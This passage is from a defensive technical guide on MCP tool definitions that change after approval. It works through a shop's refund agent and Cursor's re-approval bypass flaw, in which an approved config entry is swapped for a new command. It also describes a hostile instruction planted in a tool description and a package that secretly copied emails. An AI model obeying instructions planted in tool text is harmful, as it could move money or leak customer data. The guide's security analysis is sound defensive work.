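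Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace its command later. Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. Three researchers at the security company Check Point used this in a demonstration to gain lasting access to a victim's machine.

Cursor confirmed the flaw. Its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), describes an attacker modifying "an already trusted MCP configuration file" to run code. The public vulnerability record, CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), cites the same advisory, rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists all versions before 1.3 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment on 4 August 2025 that lists the exploitation status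 as "none".

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw. However, Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt.

The fix ties the approval to the text of the configuration file. For a remote server like the payment company's, that text is little more than a name and an address, and none of the six changes would alter it. A shop that relied on this prompt alone would get no warning of the switch to euros.

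Other products also let one approval cover several actions. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once a user trusts a project, the MCP servers in the project's configuration can start without a separate prompt. It advises users to read the server commands before trusting the project.

### Which permissions survive a change

Several independent checks can limit a refund, and a changed definition affects each of them differently.

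| Check | After the definition changes | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and scopes | Stay valid | `issue_credit` in change D, if the token doesn't cover shop credit |
| Policy engine | Its rules stay, but may name old fields | New tools and new fields, in changes A and D |
| Limits on arguments | Stay, but may assume the old unit | The 5,000-euro refund in change C, if the limit applies to the money paid |
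| Network limits | Stay valid | Change F, if the tool runs at the shop and contacts a new address |
| Confirmation by the user | Starts afresh with each call | Change C, if the screen shows euros |

Together, these checks limit what the agent can do if it obeys the hostile instruction in change E, but none of them stops the instruction from reaching the model.

The products also keep such checks separate. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes who may use an app, which actions the app may take, and when ChatGPT asks first. The outside service's own permissions are a further check, and approving one doesn't enable a new action in ChatGPT. Anthropic lets an organization restrict what Claude can do in a connected service, and Claude can never do more there than the person's own account allows. A connector that uses a shared credential can reach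 everything that credential can, so the shop should give its agent a separate credential with few rights.

Network limits are the easiest safeguard to overrate. They can't stop the payment company's server from copying data to a third party, because the copying happens outside the shop's network. They probably wouldn't have stopped the `postmark-mcp` package either, because the hidden copies were ordinary emails with one extra recipient and could leave through the email service the tool needed anyway.

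### Scopes and incremental consent

For remote servers, the client usually proves its rights with a token, a piece of text issued when the user signs in. A scope is a label on the token for one kind of access, such as `refunds:write`. MCP lets a client start with few scopes and ask for more when a call needs them, which is known as incremental consent or step-up authorization. For a refund it would go as follows:

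1. The support worker signs in, and the client receives a token with the scope `payments:read`.
2. The model calls `create_refund`. The server refuses with the web status code 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and names `refunds:write` as the scope it requires.
3. The client sends the support worker to the payment company's consent page.
4. If the support worker agrees, the client receives a token with both scopes and repeats the call.

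The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat the scopes in the refusal as authoritative for that operation, and recommends that they also request the scopes they already hold. A client that requests only the scopes in the refusal gets a token for refunds that can't read payments, then replaces it with one for reading payments that can't make refunds. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client stuck in this endless loop.

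A user on Cursor's forum reported having to log out completely before granting an extra scope (*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). A shop in that position has a reason to grant every scope at the start, which defeats the purpose of requesting scopes only when they are needed.

Incremental consent helps with a changed tool only if the change also requires a new scope. If the payment company moved refunds above 1,000 euros under a separate scope, the next such call would fail and the support worker would have to approve the new scope. Changing cents to euros requires no new scope, so the old token still works and nobody is asked to approve the change. A wider scope also doesn't prove who is at the support worker's desk. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that the MCP procedure covers what a token may do, while a different standard covers how recently and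 how strongly a person proved their identity.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol does protect tokens when a tool's sign-in moves to a different service. Clients must store their credentials under the identity of the service that issued them and must not use them with any other. If a new owner moved the payment company's sign-in, the client would have to register again.

The protocol no longer has sessions, so an approval "for this session" now exists only in the client's own records. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that companies must now check every request, whereas many used to check only the start of a session. Checking every request suits tools that change, since a tool's definition can change between two refunds in the same conversation.

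### Permissions behind a dispatcher

A server needs a record of which scopes each tool requires. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), a proposed addition to one of MCP's software kits, would let a server's developer list those scopes beside each tool. The kit would then compare them with the token before the tool runs.

With a generic dispatcher, the kit makes this comparison for the dispatcher instead of the inner tool. Suppose the payment company requires `payments:use` for its dispatcher. If the token has that scope, the kit allows the call, whether the inner call looks up a payment or refunds one. A gateway that blocks tools by the name in the request header has the same problem, because the header contains the dispatcher's name.

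The dispatcher therefore has to repeat the check after it looks up the target tool. A call to `create_refund` should need `refunds:write` and respect the 500-euro limit however it arrives. The shop's record of the approval should name the inner tool and the fingerprint of its definition. If the shop's client can't obtain the inner definitions, the shop has to approve either everything behind the dispatcher or nothing.

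### A policy engine outside the model

A policy engine is a program that receives each proposed call and allows or refuses it according to fixed rules. It can run in the client or at a gateway. A hostile instruction may persuade the model to attempt a refund, but it can't persuade the engine, which follows no instructions from the conversation. For the original refund tool, the rules could be:

```
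allow create_refund only if
    fingerprint of its definition = approved fingerprint
    fields in the call = user_id, amount
    amount <= 50000        (500 euros, in cents)
```

After change A, the engine would refuse a call that fills in `note`, so no complaint would leave the shop. After change D, it would refuse `issue_credit` because no rule allows it. Rules that list what the agent may not do are weaker. If the company renamed `amount` to `total`, a rule against any `amount` above 50000 would no longer match any call, so every refund would pass.

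The limit and the rule that customers never get back more than they paid stop the 5,000-euro refund in change C only if they apply to actual euros. The payment company could enforce the limit on the account, or the shop could pay refunds from a separate balance that it tops up each morning. If the client has already fetched the new definition, the line with the fingerprint stops the call before the engine compares any amounts.

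Even a limit on the euros actually paid out can miss errors on small refunds. With a limit of 500 euros, a 4-euro refund that becomes 400 euros still goes through. If the separate balance holds 2,000 euros, five such refunds would empty it, and the shop could lose no more than that in a day.

Commercial products offer engines of this kind. Microsoft says its Purview data-protection policies can inspect the parameters of a tool call. It also advises organizations to switch off "Allow all" on MCP connections and enable only the tools an agent needs.

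EffectGuard, the program that dry-runs risky actions, also works outside the model. In its tests, tying approval to an action's predicted effect prevented the overreach that approving a tool, a session or a set of arguments had allowed. A shop can't copy this directly if its payment company offers no dry run, so a limit on the account is the best substitute.

### Why annotations can't grant permission

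A client might skip the confirmation for any tool that the server marks as read-only with `readOnlyHint`. But the payment company could set `readOnlyHint` to `true` on `create_refund`, by mistake or on purpose, and the tool would still pay out money. If the client trusted the hint, the payment company could switch off the approval that is supposed to limit it.

OpenAI checks these hints when developers submit tools for its public directory. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour among the common reasons for rejection. Developers have to explain why each value is right, but an explanation doesn't override the value. A tool has to count as destructive even if it may do something irreversible only sometimes, for instance because of a default setting.

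A safe client can let annotations add restrictions but never remove them. If the payment company marks a tool as destructive, the client requires confirmation even if the shop had thought the tool harmless. If the company marks a tool as read-only, the client still requires confirmation until someone at the shop has classified the tool.

Even a tool that really is read-only can leak data, because the server receives whatever the model puts in the query. When a developer on OpenAI's forum asked why ChatGPT kept requesting confirmation for read-only tools, the reply in *Action Confirmation for Read only tool* cited this risk and explained that a model decides when to request confirmation, based on the whole conversation.

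### How deployed products treat changed tools

ChatGPT has one procedure for servers a company connects for its own staff and another for plugins in the public directory. Microsoft's newer agents use a third procedure.

| Product | Who checks a changed tool | When the model gets the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, custom server in a company workspace | An administrator of the workspace | After the administrator publishes the update |
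| ChatGPT, public plugin | OpenAI's automated checks | After the definition passes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, agents with dynamic tool discovery | Microsoft's automated screening | Shortly after the operator changes it, if it passes |

For company workspaces, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. An administrator can refresh the list, see changes to existing tools marked against the old version, and publish them. New tools start switched off. This protects well against change E, since the hostile sentence doesn't reach the model until an administrator has had a chance to read it.

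With change C, however, the model still receives the description "in cents" after the payment company's server has switched to euros. OpenAI warns that calls can fail if the live tool no longer matches the snapshot, but says compatible updates may keep working. It doesn't specify whether a change in wording alone would make a call fail. If the call goes through, the freeze itself causes the 5,000-euro refund. Change B would at least produce errors, but ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a tool needs review, so someone at the shop has to report the failed refunds.

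Public plugins used to be frozen too. A forum post, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, quotes a rule that locked tool names, signatures and descriptions after publication until the developer resubmitted the app. OpenAI now periodically compares the server's current definitions with the published ones. It removes deleted tools as soon as it notices the deletion, holds back new tools until they pass, and keeps using the old definition of a changed tool until the new one passes. Because OpenAI stores only the definition, not the server's code, it tells developers to keep the server compatible with the old definition while they wait. The payment company can do that for change B but not for change C.

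Microsoft's June 2026 notice, republished as itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors in Microsoft 365*, describes a feature that makes tool updates faster by letting agents fetch their tools from the server as they run. Developers previously had to repackage and republish an agent after any change to its tools. Microsoft screens new and changed tools before agents can use them and blocks any that fail. Administrators can disable an agent or limit who uses it, but they can't switch off the feature separately, and the details page no longer lists a fixed set of tools.

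After change C, such an agent would read "in euros" almost at once and could send the right amount. After change E, the shop would depend on Microsoft's screening, and the notice gives no detection rate for it. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to the descriptions of tools in use as rigorously as changes to system prompts, but that is hard for an administrator who isn't shown the list.

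An organization's owner can set each tool in Claude's connectors to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic's guide doesn't cover what happens to an "Always allow" setting when the tool's definition changes, so the organization would have to test it.

### What to do after each change

A client can respond to a change in four ways:

- Accept: it uses the tool as before and tells nobody.
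- Accept and notify: refunds continue, and the reviewer gets a message.
- Ask again: the client withholds the tool until the reviewer approves the new definition.
- Block: the client withholds the tool, discards all waiting calls and treats the old approval as void. The tool returns only after someone has tested or investigated it.

For the refund tool, these responses seem right:

| Change | What the client sees | Response | What the reviewer does |
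|---|---|---|---|
| A: optional `note` | One new optional field, all other text the same | Accept and notify | Decides whether the agent may use `note`; until then the model sees the definition without it |
| B: `user_id` becomes `customer_id` | A required field has a new name | Ask again | Checks that the field takes the same number, then updates the rules |
| C: cents become euros | Existing text has changed | Block | Converts the limits, makes a small test refund, then approves |
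| D: `issue_credit` appears | A new tool, `create_refund` the same | Accept and notify for refunds, ask again for the new tool | Decides whether the agent needs the new tool |
| E: hostile instruction | Existing text has changed | Block | Refuses, replaces the shop's credentials and contacts the company |
| F: secret copying | Nothing | Accept, for lack of any sign | Blocks the tool once the copying comes to light |

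The client can't distinguish between change C, change E and a corrected typo, because all three look like new wording. For a tool that moves money, it therefore has to block all three and leave the reviewer to tell them apart. Change A is safe to accept only because the client hides the new field. Otherwise the model would read the field's description, where an attacker could put an instruction.

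Blocking a changed tool has to stop calls to it. If a client only hides the new definition and keeps calling the tool with the old one, change C would cause repeated overpayments.

### Blocking or carrying on

The case for blocking a changed tool is that a wrong call can cost far more than the interruption. Suppose the shop makes 20 refunds an hour, each of 50 euros, and a review takes an hour. If the client blocks the tool, support workers make those refunds by hand on the payment company's website, which costs 100 euros at 5 euros of working time each. If the client carries on and the agent gets the unit wrong, the shop overpays by 4,950 euros each time, or 99,000 euros in the hour. Blocking is then cheaper on average if more than one change in 990 leads to that error. Even if the shop recovered 90% of the money, the threshold would be one in 99. Support workers will also notice that refunds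 are blocked, whereas wrong refunds may go unnoticed for days.

The best argument for carrying on is that delay also causes harm. An agent that immediately gets the new definition handles change B correctly, and probably change C as well, whereas one with an old copy gets both wrong. Most changes to tools are additions or rewordings by honest developers, and some accompany security fixes. If a definition changes on a Saturday night and the reviewer returns on Monday, customers wait until then because of what was probably a typo. Staff who often face this will look for a way around the block, perhaps by giving the agent access to the payment company's website, where none of the limits apply.

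Each argument is sound, but for different tools. For `create_refund`, blocking is the better default if the shop has a manual route for urgent refunds and a second person who can review. For a tool that only looks up delivery dates, a wrong answer does little harm, while an outage affects every customer who asks. The client can keep using that tool after an automatic scan of the new text, and the reviewer can read the text the next day. The scan may miss a hostile sentence, so this is reasonable only if the refund tool has firm limits of its own.

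### People who confirm without reading

Asking people to approve a tool again after it changes achieves nothing if they agree out of habit. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user who maintains a task list describes approving every update and asks for a way to approve them in advance. This is one person's account, but it fits what Beretta and colleagues observed, that people give blanket consent to tool calls.

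Even careful users often can't see the information they need to judge a call. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a VS Code dialog where the user reviews the tool's name and input parameters. After change C, these look exactly the same in a stale call as they did in a correct call before the change.

The support worker knows the customer, so the shop should ask them to confirm the predicted effect in euros. It should show the changed wording to the reviewer, who knows the tool, because a support worker in the middle of a conversation is the wrong person to judge a new definition.

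Fewer prompts would also help people take the remaining ones seriously. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that approves low-risk actions automatically, while purchases and other financial transactions may still need confirmation. In company workspaces, members don't get the "Always allow" button for these approvals, so someone tired of prompts can't grant permanent permission with one click.

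The shop might also allow refunds of up to 20 euros without a prompt. But if the client stores that threshold as 2000, after change C it would allow refunds of up to 2,000 euros without a prompt. Like the rest of the approval, this exemption should lapse as soon as the definition changes.

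## What to record so that a changed tool can be traced

Suppose a customer reports, the day after change C, that she received 5,000 euros instead of 50. An ordinary log of calls and results has one line about her refund:

```
12:07  create_refund  user_id=u_2210  amount=5000  "Refund successful"
```

Last week's correct refunds produced the same log line, apart from the time and the customer number. The meaning of 5000 depends on the definition the model had read, which isn't in the log. Fetching the tool list now returns the new text, "in euros", and anyone who compared the call with that text would conclude that the model had misread the unit.

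### The fields of a fuller record

| Field | Entry for the refund at 12:07 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fingerprint `3fa2…`, with the full text stored under it | What had the model read about this tool? |
| Catalogue | Fingerprint `91be…` | Which other tools were in its context? |
| Time of listing | 12:00 | How old was the definition? |
| Server version | 3.2 | Which release did the company report? |
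| Arguments | `u_2210`, 5000 | What did the agent ask for? |
| Validation | Passed, no repair | Did the software alter the model's call? |
| Approval | The payments reviewer's, 5 October 2026 | Who allowed this, and within what limits? |
| Result | "Refund successful" | What did the server report? |
| Observed effect | 5,000.00 EUR, added from the next day's statement | How much money moved? |

The shop can store each definition's text once and put only the fingerprint in each record. The 58 tool definitions that Anthropic measured at 55,000 tokens come to roughly 220,000 characters. Copying them into each of 1,000 daily records would take about 220 megabytes a day, while the fingerprints would take 64 kilobytes.

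The client should record the tool definition as the model received it, which may differ from what the server sent. For instance, the client may have hidden the `note` field after change A. If the call went through a generic dispatcher, the record should include the inner tool's name and definition. If the software repaired a call, the record should include both the original and the repaired version, so that nobody blames the model for a value the repair introduced.

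The server version is now easier to collect because the July revision of Model Context Protocol recommends that servers identify themselves in every result. For a package that runs at the shop, the client should record the exact version it installed. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Help Net Security's summary of a paper by the security company Noma, notes that servers set to `@latest` fetch new package versions whenever the agent loads. A log that copied only the setting would contain `@latest` both before and after a change.

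### One investigation, done twice

Suppose every customer that day is due 50 euros and the agent makes a refund every three minutes, starting at 12:01. As in the earlier example of a stale definition, the client fetched the tool list at 12:00 with a lifetime of one hour, and the company switched to euros at 12:05. At 13:01 the client fetched the new definition and the model began to send 50, but at 13:22, in one conversation, it copied 5000 from an earlier refund. The shop overpaid 19 customers by 4,950 euros each, a total of 94,050 euros.

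Without the stored definition, the investigator has only the times, arguments and results. Every result is "Refund successful", so the results don't show which refunds were wrong. The amounts drop from 5000 to 50 at 13:01, but that drop would be hard to see in a real shop, where refunds vary in size.

An investigator can use an itemised statement from the payment company to narrow down when the meaning of `amount` changed. Until 12:04 an `amount` of 5000 matches a payment of 50 euros, and from 12:07 it matches one of 5,000 euros. The investigator can also compare the payments with the orders to find all 19 overpayments and date the first.

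The cause is still unknown because the evidence fits at least three explanations. The model may have read "in euros" and ignored it, which calls for a different model or prompt. The client may have given the model an old definition, which calls for more up-to-date definitions. Or the company may have changed the unit without updating the definition, which calls for a complaint to the company.

**With the stored definition.** The investigator can now sort the refunds by what the model had read:

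| Refunds | Definition the model read | `amount` sent | Server version | Customer received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 and 12:04 | "in cents" | 5000 | 3.1 | 50 euros |
| 12:07 to 12:58 (18 refunds) | "in cents" | 5000 | 3.2 | 5,000 euros |
| 13:01 onwards, except 13:22 | "in euros" | 50 | 3.2 | 50 euros |
| 13:22 | "in euros" | 5000 | 3.2 | 5,000 euros |

In 18 cases, the model correctly followed an outdated definition. The client had kept the definition no longer than the company allowed, but the company had switched units before that period ended. In the remaining case, the model had the correct definition and still sent the wrong amount. An investigator who relied on the current definition would have blamed the model for all 19.

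| Question | Calls and results | With the statement | With the statement and stored definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many refunds were wrong? | Unknown | 19 | 19 |
| From when? | Unknown | From the refund at 12:07 | From the refund at 12:07 |
| What was at fault? | Unknown | Unknown | A stale definition 18 times, the model once |

The stored definitions also help before the statement arrives. The two listing times show that the text changed between 12:00 and 13:01, so only 20 refunds need checking instead of the shop's whole history. The server version narrows this to the 18 refunds from 12:07 onwards, if the company raised the version number when it switched units. The refund at 13:22 stands out even without the statement, because 5000 under "in euros" can only mean 5,000 euros.

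### What OpenTelemetry records

Many developers will use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, rather than design such a record themselves. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named attributes. The spans from one request form a trace. A refund could produce an `invoke_agent` span for the agent's run, a span for each model call, and an `execute_tool` span for the refund.

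OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which attributes software should record:

| Information | Attribute | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| The tool's description | `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended if available |
| All definitions the model could use | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Only if someone turns it on |
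| The call's arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if someone turns it on |
| The call's result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if someone turns it on |

With these defaults, the shop would have a record of the description of `create_refund`, which contains "in cents", but not of the 5000. If the company had put the unit only in the description of the `amount` field, the shop would have neither the unit nor the 5000. The conventions advise against recording full definitions by default because they can be large. Storing each text only once largely solves that problem. The conventions leave out arguments and results by default because these may be sensitive.

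For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping instructions, inputs and outputs in separate storage with its own access controls, and putting a reference to them on the span. A shop could store tool definitions the same way, although the conventions don't yet define a standard format for the reference. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans to save money, so a shop that needs to account for every refund has to exempt `create_refund` from sampling.

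Products that build on the conventions record different amounts. TruLens' *MCP Instrumentation* lists the tool's description and input schema among the attributes it captures for each MCP call, so its users would have the wording of both. For its official Python kit, Model Context Protocol lists two of OpenTelemetry's AI attributes for a tool call, the type of operation and the tool's name. The kit creates spans by default but doesn't send them to storage until the developer installs a component called an exporter.

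OpenTelemetry's older list of attributes for the protocol, titled *MCP*, covers the method, the protocol version, the address of a resource and the session. None of these identifies the server's version or the tool's definition, and the protocol's July revision removed sessions. For now, a team that wants the fuller record has to add its own attributes. The standard is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August.

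### Following one refund across two companies

To ask the payment company about a particular refund, the shop needs an identifier that appears in both companies' records. Model Context Protocol has fixed the names of three keys for this, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which travel in a request's `_meta` field:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
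}
```

The longer number identifies the whole trace, and the shorter one identifies the span that made the call. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, the Python kit adds and reads these identifiers automatically when both sides use it. The shop can then quote the trace number when asking what the server did with the refund. The shop won't see the company's spans unless the company shares them.

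The identifiers contain no information about the definition, but `baggage` can carry extra names and values, so the shop could put the fingerprint there. If the company stores the fingerprint, both sides will have a record of which text the model used. Customer data doesn't belong in `baggage`, because `baggage` may be passed along to other services.

### The end of MCP's own logging feature

MCP also lets a server send the client log messages about the server's operation. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) defines eight severity levels and gives configuration changes as an example for the `notice` level. The payment company could have used such a message to announce the switch to euros, if the client had asked for log messages with its request.

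The July revision deprecated this feature. It still works, but new software should not adopt it, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows it to be removed in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that established logging systems work better and that the feature burdened every client and server while adding little value.

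The recommended replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for servers that run on the user's machine, standard error, a text stream that the client can capture. The company's remote server has no equivalent way to send logs to the shop, since its logs stay on the company's machines. The shop loses little for tracing changes, because the server's code determined what was reported, and the messages described the server's work rather than what the model had read.

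### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must build in this capability. Under other articles, providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

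These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

An agent that ranks job applicants with outside tools would fall into the first group, but one that only makes refunds probably falls into neither. Article 12 doesn't mention tool definitions, so it's unclear whether a log without them is enough. A provider will need them in the log anyway if it wants to show whether a modification came from its own system or from someone else's tool.

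### Personal data and secrets

A refund record contains a customer number and an amount, and after change A it might contain a whole complaint. The usual solution is redaction, in which software removes or replaces sensitive values before storing the record. The shop could replace `u_2210` with a code that stays the same for that customer, so an investigator can still match repeated refunds.

Redaction is harder when tools change, because a rule that removes `user_id` stops working when change B renames the field. It is safer to store only the values of fields that someone has approved for logging, and just the names of any others, though an investigator may need the value in a new field. Tool definitions rarely contain customer data, so the shop can usually keep them in full for years, even if it soon deletes the arguments.

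### Who can falsify the record

The client writes the record, so an intruder who controls the client can write false entries. The payment company might also doubt a record that the shop produced itself while claiming back 94,050 euros. Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits, is the common remedy. One way to make edits detectable is to chain the entries by computing

`h_n = SHA256(h_(n-1) + entry_n)`

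where `h_(n-1)` is the hash stored with the previous entry and `+` joins the two texts. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. An intruder could recompute the whole chain, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its systems.

The chain protects entries only after the client has written them. An entry that was false from the start still fits the chain, and a refund the client never recorded leaves no gap. To find false or missing entries, the shop has to compare its records with a source the client doesn't control, such as a gateway's log or the bank statement.

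### What stays out of sight

Even an honest record covers only what the client could observe. After change F, every field would look normal.

It is also hard to establish why the model made a particular call. According to Help Net Security's article, defenders can see an agent load a Skill, a file of instructions, into its context, but linking a later action to a particular instruction is guesswork. Tool descriptions have the same problem. After change E, the record would show that the hostile sentence was in the context when the model made a strange call, but not that the sentence caused it. If the shop has stored the text, it can at least rerun the request several times with and without the sentence and compare the results.

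### Alerts

None of these records would have stopped a refund, because nobody was reading them. A common addition is an alert for each new fingerprint. In the example, that alert would have come at 13:01, after 18 overpayments worth 89,100 euros, because the client didn't fetch the new definition until then. An alert for each new server version would have come with the first wrong refund at 12:07. But that alert depends on the company raising the version number, and it would also go off at every routine release.

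A read-back after each refund doesn't depend on the version number and would also have caught the model's mistake at 13:22. If the alert only emails the reviewer, the agent keeps making 20 refunds an hour until someone opens the email, so for `create_refund` the alert should also suspend the tool.
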